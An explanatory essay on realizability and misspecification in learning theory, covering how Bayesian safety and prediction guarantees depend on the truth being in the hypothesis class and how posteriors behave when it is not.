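# Realizability assumptions in learning-theoretic safety guarantees, and what happens when they fail

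## What does it mean for the truth to be in the hypothesis class?

Learning theory, a part of computer science and statistics, studies what a learner can infer from data, how much data it needs, and how large its errors can be. A learning-theoretic safety guarantee is a theorem in this field about the harm a learner might cause. It might show that a learner built in a certain way will rarely cause an accident, or will ask a person for help when its own answer could be wrong. Researchers want such theorems because nobody can test an AI system in every situation it will meet.

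Every guarantee of this sort holds only where its premises do, and one common premise is realizability. The learner begins with a fixed set of candidate descriptions, called hypotheses, of the world, a person or a labelling rule. This set is the learner's hypothesis class, and realizability is the assumption that it contains the true description. When no hypothesis in the class is exactly true, the class is misspecified.

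*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when a plausible theory of the world predicts too much harm from it. The main theorem shows that, for a chosen small failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability predicted by any theory on a shortlist of those the data support well. The theorem requires the true theory to have some positive weight w in the system's starting beliefs, and the shortlist's cutoff to be lower than δ times w. If w is zero, the theorem does not apply, though the guardrail may still work.

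Misspecified classes are much older than AI. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. He treated sunrises as flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, so his hypothesis class contained only the possible biases from 0 to 1. After k sunrises in n days, the probability of another under his rule is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which puts the chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow at about one in 1.8 million. As Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, sunrises on different days are clearly not independent, so the truth lies outside Laplace's class and the proof that his forecasts converge does not apply.

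Some assumption is still unavoidable. Given any rule for forecasting a string of zeros and ones, one can build a string that takes, at every step, the value the rule rated less likely. The rule then never gives the actual outcome more than an even chance, even though the string has no randomness in it. A theorist therefore has to restrict what the truth can be or settle for doing about as well as the best hypothesis in the class, which is the goal of an agnostic guarantee.

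### What has to be in the class

"The truth" means different things in different theorems.

| What has to be in the class | A hypothesis is | Guarantees that need it |
|---|---|---|
| A labelling rule | a function from cases to labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe" | error bounds for classifiers; "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, where every prediction must be accurate and the learner may abstain only a limited number of times |
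| An environment | a probability law for what happens next, given the history and the action | bounds on harm, and on an agent's loss while it learns |
| A demonstrator's policy | a probability law for what a particular person would do in each situation | imitation learning, where a system copies that person and can ask for help |
| A model of choice | a law that connects a person's goals with the person's behaviour | reward inference, where a system works out goals from behaviour |

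In the textbook case, the truth is the rule that produced all the labels, and it belongs to a finite class of |H| rules. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs*, recalls the standard result that about ln(|H|/δ)/ε random examples suffice to find a rule with error rate at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a class of 2^20 rules (about a million), with ε and δ both at 1%, that is 1,847 examples. The argument depends on the true rule being in the class, because the learner picks a rule that has made no mistakes on the examples, and without the true rule there may be no such rule.

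A theorem can need only one row of the table. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) assumes that the demonstrator's policy is in a known countable class but assumes nothing about the environment, since an imitator doesn't need to learn how the world works. The harm bound requires more. In Bengio and colleagues' example of an agent in a fully observed world, each theory covers both how the world responds to actions and how the agent that produced the data chose them, and the true theory has to get both right.

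### The step that uses the assumption

Before it sees any data, a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a positive prior weight, and these weights sum to 1. As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to those data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior. To forecast the next observation, the learner averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior. This forecaster is called the Bayesian mixture.

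Write μ for the truth, w for its prior weight and ξ for the mixture. The probability that ξ gives to a whole data sequence x is a weighted sum over the hypotheses, and if the truth is among them, one term of the sum is w · μ(x). The other terms cannot be negative. Drop them, and what remains is the dominance inequality:

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), for every sequence x.

This is the only place where realizability enters. A prior with this property has a "grain of truth", a phrase from game theory.

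The rest is bookkeeping with KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average log-likelihood advantage per observation that the true distribution has over the other one, and it is zero only when the two agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the advantages at the separate steps add up to the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) for the whole sequence. By dominance that ratio never exceeds 1/w. Hence

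total expected KL error of the mixture ≤ ln(1/w).

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this result for observations from any finite alphabet, and the bound does not depend on the number of observations. The total is also a regret, which is how much worse a learner does in total than a stated comparison, here a forecaster who knew the truth from the start.

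Suppose the learner's prior gives the truth weight w = 2^-20, a little under one in a million. Its total expected KL error over all time is then at most ln(1/w), or about 13.9 nats. With two possible outcomes per step, the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability is at most half the KL error at that step. The forecast is therefore off by more than 0.1 on fewer than 700 steps in expectation, even if the learner runs for a billion steps.

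Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about a coin that in fact always lands heads. It gives "the coin always lands heads" a prior weight of 2^-20 and "the coin is fair" the remaining weight. Its forecast probability of heads stays close to one half for the first fifteen flips, then reaches 0.75 after twenty and 0.9995 after thirty. Its total error levels off at 13.9 nats.

If we remove "always heads" from the class, the learner has only the fair coin left and loses ln 2, about 0.69 nats, on every flip. Its total loss is 13.9 nats by flip 20 and 69 by flip 100, and it grows without limit. The dominance inequality still holds, but with w = 0 it becomes ξ(x) ≥ 0, which is true of every forecaster, and the bound ln(1/w) is infinite. More data cannot help, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a hypothesis with zero prior weight always has zero posterior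 weight.

The bound of 13.9 nats applies to the average over sequences the truth might produce, but a safety case usually needs a bound that holds on nearly all of them. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a bound on the total error of e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)), which holds with probability 1 − δ. For the same w and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 333 nats, which is much larger but still finite. It also depends on w through ln(1/w).

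### Membership and prior weight

In the uniform form of realizability, the truth is in the class, and the same bound holds whichever member it is. Krishnamurthy's classification bound is uniform, and it worsens as the class grows. In the Bayesian form, the truth has prior weight w, and the bound worsens as w shrinks. The difference disappears for a finite class with equal weights, because w is then 1/|H| and ln(1/w) equals the ln |H| in the classification bound.

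In practice, a bound's usefulness depends on how fast it worsens as w, the prior weight on the true environment, shrinks. Halving w adds only 0.69 nats to a bound that grows with ln(1/w), but many safety guarantees scale with 1/w instead. To see why, suppose a designer proves that a system fails with probability at most δ on average over environments drawn from the prior. The true environment contributes w times its own failure probability to that average, so its own failure probability is at most δ/w. The proof in effect treats the true environment as a draw from the prior, which loosens the bound by a factor of 1/w. With w = 2^-20 and an average failure rate of one in a million, the bound on the real failure probability is 1.05, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

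Cohen and colleagues note that errors tend to grow with log(1/w) for a predictor that averages over all hypotheses, and with 1/w for one that uses only the most probable. Their imitator uses a few top-ranked hypotheses and behaves like the second kind. Its caution threshold must also be below w, and their bound on how often it asks for help then grows with the fourth power of 1/w. At w = 2^-20, that factor is about 10^24. They call this dependence a weakness and say they have no general advice on how to estimate w, which the designer must do to choose the threshold.

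In a class with a continuum of members, such as Laplace's, the truth can be in the class and still have prior weight w = 0. A prior spread smoothly over all biases from 0 to 1 gives each single bias, including the true one, weight zero. Laplace's rule still converges to the right answer for every coin, because biases close to the true one together have positive weight and forecast almost as well. Hutter shows that for smoothly parametrised classes, a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations replaces the constant ln(1/w). Theorems stated for countable classes, such as the harm and imitation bounds, do not carry over to such classes without further work.

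### Nearly true hypotheses

Requiring the class to contain μ exactly is a strong assumption, but some of the bounds still hold when it contains only a close approximation. Suppose the class lacks μ but contains a hypothesis with prior weight w′, and the total KL divergence from μ to that hypothesis over the whole sequence is at most c. Hutter shows that the mixture's total error is then at most ln(1/w′) + c. The bounds also cover a μ that picks one of several hypotheses at random at the start and follows it from then on, even though this μ may not be in the class.

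Over the whole sequence, any fixed discrepancy, however small, eventually outgrows the prior term. If the truth is a fair coin and the best member of the class has bias 0.51, the divergence is 0.0002 nats per flip, which adds only 2 nats over ten thousand flips but 200 over a million. A constant c therefore requires a neighbour whose forecasts become right in the long run. Ryabko studies a related premise, the "middle case", in which the truth can be anything for which some predictor in the class has an error that converges to zero.

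Approximate realizability has no single definition, and how much it weakens a guarantee depends on the theorem. In imitation learning, according to *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* (2020), the imitator has an extra performance bias when the class can represent the expert only up to some error. Cohen and colleagues do not cover approximate realizability in their theorems, but they concede that exact realizability is often infeasible because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

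### Merging of opinions

The classical guarantee for Bayesian learners is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It assumes absolute continuity, which means that every event to which the learner gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Under this assumption, with true probability one, the learner's probabilities for all future events become uniformly close to the true ones as the data accumulate. This includes statements about the infinite future, such as "all ravens ever observed will be black". In *Merging and testing opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) describe the evidence under this theorem as "a near perfect guide to the future".

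Positive prior weight w on the truth guarantees absolute continuity. If ξ gives an event probability zero, dominance forces w times its true probability to be zero, so the true probability is zero too. Absolute continuity is a slightly weaker condition, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example that shows the difference. The true process produces ones with probability 2/3 until the first zero, then behaves like a fair coin. A learner who believes only in the fair coin has no grain of truth, because the probability it gives to a run of t ones is (3/4)^t times the true probability, and this factor shrinks towards zero. Absolute continuity still holds, because a zero eventually appears with probability one, and after that the learner's predictions are exactly right.

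The premise of absolute continuity can hardly be weaker. Pomatto and colleagues show that it must hold if a learner gives every finite history positive probability and still merges with the truth. Suppose a learner is certain that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads two times in three. The learner never gets any closer to the truth. Absolute continuity fails here because the learner gives probability zero to an event that is certain to happen, namely that the frequency of heads settles at 2/3.

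When people cite Blackwell and Dubins's theorem for safety, it matters that the theorem gives no rate, unlike the ln(1/w) bound, and does not cover a single fixed member of a continuous class. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two learners with smooth priors who watch flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. Their first forecasts of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 flips both forecasts are near 0.65, and the distance between the learners' beliefs about the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which needs its own smoothness conditions, explains this result. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not, because both learners gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

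For a learner that acts, merging also concerns only the future under its own policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses merging to show that an agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly. But an agent that never tries an action can stay wrong about the action's consequences forever, even if the truth is in its hypothesis class.

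## Why would the truth lie outside the class?

The ln(1/w) bound and the merging theorem both assume that the learner's class contains the truth. Three arguments suggest that a real-world learner's class won't. They prove different things, and each proves less than people often assume.

### The world is bigger than the learner

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to model. An exact model of that world would include an exact model of Emmy, so it would have to be as big as she is, yet fit in her head along with everything else. She therefore can't store even one exact hypothesis about her world, and a Bayesian learner needs many hypotheses.

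A short description can determine a huge object, as when a few lines of code generate as many digits of pi as anyone wants, so the world's size alone doesn't prevent a smaller agent from representing it. Demski and Garrabrant accept this. They write that an agent much smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. But a Bayesian learner has to multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and it can't do that if it can't compute the probability. The argument from the world's size therefore still holds if it is about limits on computation rather than storage.

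Vanessa Kosoy argues on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent itself. She says Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because they assign this probability one. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with misspecified classes.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, offers a counterexample in which a learner has to find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. The first function gives the size of the largest group of points with a link between every pair, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either function in general. But the learner can ask for the label of a graph with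 ten points and every possible link. The label is 10 under the first function and 1 under the second, so the learner can identify the function from that one label.

The example shows that a learner can identify a truth it cannot compute. The learner still can't predict the label of a large, tangled graph, and most safety guarantees are about prediction. According to a reply in the same discussion, such cases are contrived, and it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement rather than a proof, though it is hard to dispute for the whole universe. It is much less convincing when the class only has to contain a labelling rule or one person's policy.

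### The world can react to the prediction

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a mapmaker who wants to publish an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any map the mapmaker publishes will be wrong. A more powerful computer would not help, even though the finished road is easy to draw.

This paradox arises only if the world reacts abruptly and against the forecast. Suppose the mapmaker announces a probability f that the road will turn left, and the builders then turn left with probability g(f). The forecast is accurate if g(f) = f. If g is continuous, some forecast is always accurate. For example, if the builders turn left with probability 1 − f, a forecast of 1/2 is accurate. But if they turn left whenever f is below 1/2 and right otherwise, g jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equaling f, so no forecast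 is accurate.

Such worlds arise in competitive games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the other's move will play whatever beats it. Kosoy concludes more generally that if another agent predicts you perfectly, you cannot have a perfect model of that agent, because it would contain a perfect model of you, which you could consult and then contradict. Demski and Garrabrant argue that assuming realizability can be inconsistent in game theory, whereas in ordinary machine learning the assumption may be unrealistic but can usually be made without contradiction.

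### A class that excludes nothing learns nothing

A class that contains every possible rule for labelling ten cases yes or no has 1,024 rules. After nine cases have been labelled, two rules remain, and they disagree about the tenth. Similarly, a forecaster that gives every sequence of t bits the same probability, 2^-t, always puts the chance of the next bit being 1 at one half, even after a million 1s in a row. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, draws the usual "no free lunch" lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others.

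With only ten cases, a Bayesian could keep all 1,024 rules and learn by giving them unequal weights. This is impossible for infinite sequences. There are uncountably many, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses, so it must leave almost all of them out. The truth may still be among the hypotheses the prior includes, but it may not be, so realizability is a substantive assumption about the world that could be false.

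### A class of every computable world

The strongest reply is to make the class so broad that it must contain the truth. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over every computable distribution, meaning every distribution for which some program can calculate the probability of any finite sequence. There are only countably many programs, so the mixture can give each one a positive weight, and the ln(1/w) bound holds for all of these distributions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the class "includes essentially any conceivable natural environment". Sterkenburg objects that this argument commits its defenders to the view that nature is computable, a view that is hard to evaluate.

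A broader class also leaves less prior weight for each world. If the weight halves with every extra bit of program length, a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe has prior weight w = 2^-1000. A bound of ln(1/w) is a manageable 693 nats, but a bound that grows with 1/w contains a factor of about 10^301.

A deeper problem is that no program can compute this predictor. The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. It relies on the sequence described earlier, in which each bit is the one the forecaster rated less likely. If the forecaster is a program, another program can generate the sequence, so the sequence is computable. A predictor that covers every computable sequence should converge on it, but this one never does. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) quantifies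 the contradiction. A computable mixture would give the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^-t, while dominance requires at least w. If w is 2^-20, the two bounds contradict each other at bit 21.

The class of computable worlds leaves out worlds that contain its own predictor. For example, a world that always does the opposite of what Solomonoff's mixture forecasts can't be computable, because the mixture would learn to predict it if it were. The mixture therefore gives that world no weight.

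Leonid Levin's later version enlarges the class so that it contains its own mixture. It admits distributions that a program can only approximate from below, and whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. But a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, and a program generally can't approximate that ratio from below. The forecasts are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right number, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Sterkenburg shows that widening the class to all limit-computable predictors brings back Putnam's contradiction, as does every step further up the standard hierarchy of computability.

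*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the defence that a practical system could just use the approximations. Sterkenburg replies that the system has to stop approximating at some point to issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a program, and some computable sequence defeats it.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any limit n, some program can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n, but that program must be roughly that complex itself. Simple predictors can succeed on some very complex sequences, such as a million random bits followed by zeros forever, but a learner that covers all worlds up to a given complexity must be about as complex as those worlds. This result is the closest thing to a theorem behind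 the size argument.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that Solomonoff's mixture is useful even if the world isn't computable. On any sequence, its total log loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most ln(1/w), where w is now that predictor's weight in the mixture. This agnostic guarantee covers only predictions. The optimality results they cite for an agent's actions still assume realizability.

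### Several Bayesian agents

When Bayesian learners interact, each learner's environment includes the others. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this case in 1993 for infinitely repeated games in which every player chooses a best reply to their own beliefs. If each player also gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually use, play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition is hard to meet because the other players are choosing best replies too, so the class has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that same class. Finding a reasonably large class with this property is called the grain of truth problem.

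*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small class of policies that contains a best reply to any beliefs about its members. The policies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always scores higher in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains every policy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the policy that never defects first. If "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, is added to the class, the best reply to some beliefs is no longer in it.

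Players who try to simulate each other never finish, because A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

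Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0 and the answer is false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. In the road example, the builders would toss a coin when the forecast is exactly 1/2.

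Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the class, and agents that act optimally with respect to that mixture. Bayesian agents of equal power can therefore include each other in their classes, which is not possible with Solomonoff's mixture.

Finding a reflective oracle takes a lot of computation. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, using a search through tables of tentative answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k questions to a precision of 2^-k, and the search backtracks when it finds no consistent way to extend a table. It eventually settles on a correct oracle, but nobody can tell when it has. At stage 10, there are already about 10^30 possible tables.

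Even then, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The second player loses two rounds in three and could easily do better. But it starts out nearly certain that any deviation would mean zero reward forever, so it never deviates and never learns that this belief is wrong. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this outcome. They draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. Because this keeps them trying different actions, they converge to approximate equilibrium.

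Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the proof, with an explicit class of strategies and a mixture that belongs to the class and dominates every member. Purely Bayesian players who know the game, but not each other's strategies, now provably converge to approximate equilibrium. In unknown games, the players still need Thompson sampling, and their strategies are still only limit-computable.

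Wyeth and colleagues also explain why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply to their class. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs stop players from learning to predict each other. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same value, and a random change almost surely breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues allow only countably many environments, which rules out arbitrary changes of this kind, and the oracle's answers can make the two values exactly equal.

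This solution works only if all players consult the same reflective oracle, and many such oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how anyone could justify it, although it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes another framework, for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Reflective oracles do not resolve the size argument, since agents built on them still need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant note.

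### How close is close enough?

A class that leaves out the exact truth is sometimes good enough, because it contains a close approximation. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies Laplace's rule to a coin outside its class, one that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The forecast never reflects the alternation, but it settles at one half, which is correct as a long-run frequency. A coin that lands in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on) is also outside the class, but it does the forecaster much more harm because the forecast never settles. After 31 flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails.

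Closeness to the truth on average is the wrong test of a hypothesis about a rare catastrophe. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the best hypothesis in the class puts the chance at 1 in 10 million. The hypothesis is very close to the truth by KL divergence, at 0.000036 nats per action, which is less than a fifth of the divergence between a fair coin and one with bias 0.51. But over 100,000 actions the real chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, and the hypothesis puts it at 1%. Data won't expose the error before the first catastrophe, because until then every uneventful action counts slightly in favour of the hypothesis that underrates the danger.

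To be "good enough", a hypothesis would have to assign catastrophe at least 1/c of its true probability, for some known number c, in every situation the system can reach and for every action open to it. If c is 100, as in the example, a system that must keep the true risk of each action below one in a million can allow only actions with a predicted risk below one in 100 million. This condition is a form of the dominance inequality, applied to one action at a time and only to harm. It is weaker than realizability, since the hypothesis may be wrong about everything else. But someone has to know c before seeing any catastrophes, and c has to hold for actions that nobody has tried, including those that an agent picks because its model underestimates their danger.

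## What does Bayesian updating do when every hypothesis is false?

Bayes' rule works the same way whether or not the class contains the truth. The weights always sum to 1, so the learner behaves as if one of its hypotheses must be true, and data can only move weight from one hypothesis to another.

Each observation x multiplies the odds of hypothesis g against hypothesis h by g(x)/h(x), so it adds ln(g(x)/h(x)) to the log-odds. If the observations are independent draws from the truth, the average addition is the KL divergence from the truth to h minus that from the truth to g, so the odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. In a finite class, nearly all the posterior weight ends up on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, or on several that tie.

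### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.8, and gives them equal prior weight. The KL divergence is 0.087 nats per toss for 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8. After 100 tosses, the expected log-odds favour 0.3 by 13.6 nats, or odds of about 800,000 to 1. But in about one run in ten, the coin lands heads at least 57 times and the learner favours 0.8 instead. After 1,000 tosses, the learner favours 0.8 in fewer than one run in 10,000. With enough data, the learner becomes practically certain that the probability of heads is 0.3, even though it is 0.5.

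Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the first general result of this kind. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set that depends on the class, the prior and the true distribution. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior need not converge within it.

Suppose a learner observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log-odds of 0.6 against 0.4, and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. One hypothesis has a posterior probability of at least 99% whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by 12 or more. This is true in 27% of runs after 100 tosses, 73% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. More data make near-certainty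 more common, even though the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so the favored hypothesis keeps changing, though the time between changes can be very long.

Before the first toss, this learner's forecast is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which equals the true probability of 0.5. Updating makes the forecast worse, because it shifts weight toward whichever hypothesis better fits the tosses, and only an equal mixture of the two matches the truth.

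### When does the posterior concentrate in larger classes?

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very large classes and gave a rate. Their theorem is about independent data and a KL-closest hypothesis P* at a finite divergence from the truth. It has two main conditions:

- The prior gives enough weight to hypotheses that predict almost as well as P*. For a target distance ε that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, this weight must be at least exp(−Lnε²) for some constant L.
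- The class is not too complex. At most exp(nε²) convex sets must be enough to cover the hypotheses at any given distance from P* beyond ε, and every distribution in each set must fit data from the truth measurably worse than P* does.

The posterior weight on hypotheses further from P* than a constant multiple of ε then tends to zero. A convex set contains all mixtures of its members, so the second condition also restricts mixtures outside the class.

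Many ordinary models meet conditions like these. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that exponential models, a family that includes coin tosses and the normal distribution, behave well under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right regression function (the average outcome for each input). But *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that prior weight near P* is not enough by itself.

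The posterior takes longer to concentrate on the best hypothesis when that hypothesis is false than when it is true. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) gives the example of a coin with two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, tails outnumber heads in 50 tosses less than once in a million runs. If it is 0.6, this happens in about 6% of runs, and the learner then favours 0.2, the worse hypothesis. A large class can contain so many bad hypotheses, each with some chance of fitting the data better than the best one, that at least one of them always does.

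### Classifiers that win by luck

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that this can go on forever. In their construction, each example has a yes/no label and infinitely many yes/no features, and each classifier repeats one feature. The good feature is wrong on 20% of examples, at random. For the bad features, suppose that 70% of examples are hard. On a hard example, each bad feature is an independent coin toss, and on an easy one, they are all correct. Every bad classifier therefore has a true error rate of 35%.

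Bayes' rule doesn't apply directly to bare classifiers, because they don't assign probabilities to data. The usual fix is to add an unknown error rate that is assumed to be the same for every input. This makes the class misspecified, because the features together reveal much more about the label than any one classifier does.

After m examples, the good classifier has made about 0.2m mistakes, and the best probability it can give to the labels is about 2^(−0.72m). Any one bad classifier gets all m examples right with probability about 2^(−0.70m), so one of the first 2^(0.70m) bad classifiers probably does. If prior weights fall roughly as 1/k down the list, as they do in some common priors, this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.70m), and it gives the labels a probability of 1. Its posterior weight therefore exceeds the good classifier's by a factor that grows exponentially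 with m. The lucky classifier is still wrong on 35% of new examples, and as more data arrive, a different lucky classifier replaces it.

When the best classifier in the class errs 20% of the time, a learner that uses the single most probable classifier can end up with any error rate up to about 36%. Grünwald and Langford prove that full Bayes, which averages over the posterior, can have error rates up to about 26%, and they suspect that 36% is possible there too. Such failures can occur with any prior weight below 1 on the best hypothesis, and however small its KL divergence from the truth. A rule that minimises the observed error rate plus a penalty for low prior weight does converge to the best error rate in the class.

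None of this contradicts the concentration theorems. Grünwald and Langford say those theorems usually assume either a simple class, such as a finite one, or a class that contains all mixtures of its members, and their class is neither. They acknowledge as a weakness that statisticians have mostly used this way of adding error rates for classifiers with real-valued outputs. They put the problem to three Bayesians, and all three chose the same method.

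### Linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in one of the most widely used models in statistics. An earlier version of the paper (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes the main experiment most fully. The learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 inputs and averages over models that use different numbers of them. In truth, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The class contains this relationship, and its only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. About half of the data points are "easy", with all the inputs and Y exactly 0. The rest have noise with variance 1/20. The KL-closest hypothesis has the right coefficients and the right average variance, 1/40.

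The easy points fit the true relationship perfectly, yet over 30 runs standard Bayes put its weight on models with far too many inputs and was overconfident about its accuracy. Van Ommen reports that its squared error was about three times the optimum until about 100 data points. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data when the learner had 100 possible inputs instead of 50. In a control experiment where the noise assumption was true, the extra inputs did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen expect that with infinitely many inputs Bayes would never recover, but they have not proved it. They call the design "evilly chosen", though the effect is smaller but still present when the easy points have a little noise and lie elsewhere.

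Van Ommen explains the failure by how the mixture combines overfitted hypotheses, which have wrong coefficients and a noise variance that is too small. The mixture's forecast is narrow when all the inputs are 0, because these hypotheses all give forecasts close to 0, and wide for other inputs, where their forecasts differ. The mixture can therefore imitate noise that varies with the input, which no single hypothesis in the class can do. As a result, it can have a lower log loss than the KL-closest hypothesis even though most of its members are much worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run the mixture's total log loss was 30 nats lower after about 90 data points. The learner's own prior would have given such a lead a probability below e^(−30), so it can also be a sign of misspecification.

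### Slower updating

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to reduce the influence of the data. They use a tempered posterior, in which a hypothesis's weight is proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood raised to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η to 1 gives standard Bayes, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged.

Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data by trying a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log loss of predicting each observation with a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the tempered posterior given the earlier observations. It picks the η with the lowest total. A single hypothesis can't benefit from averaging, so a low total means that most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that predict well individually. Choosing η by the mixture's log loss doesn't work,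 because hypercompression makes that loss low even when the individual hypotheses predict poorly.

In a version of the experiment with polynomials, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as much data as when the noise assumption was true, which is about as good as one could expect when half of the points carry almost no information. When the class contained the truth, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

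Tempering changes how fast the weight moves, but it still moves toward the KL-closest hypothesis. For the fair coin with candidates 0.3 and 0.8, η = 0.1 reduces the expected log-odds after 100 tosses from 13.6 nats to 1.36, or odds of about 4 to 1. After 1,000 tosses, the expected log-odds reach 13.6 nats again. With candidates 0.4 and 0.6, the learner still switches indefinitely between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other, but the swings take about 100 times as many tosses.

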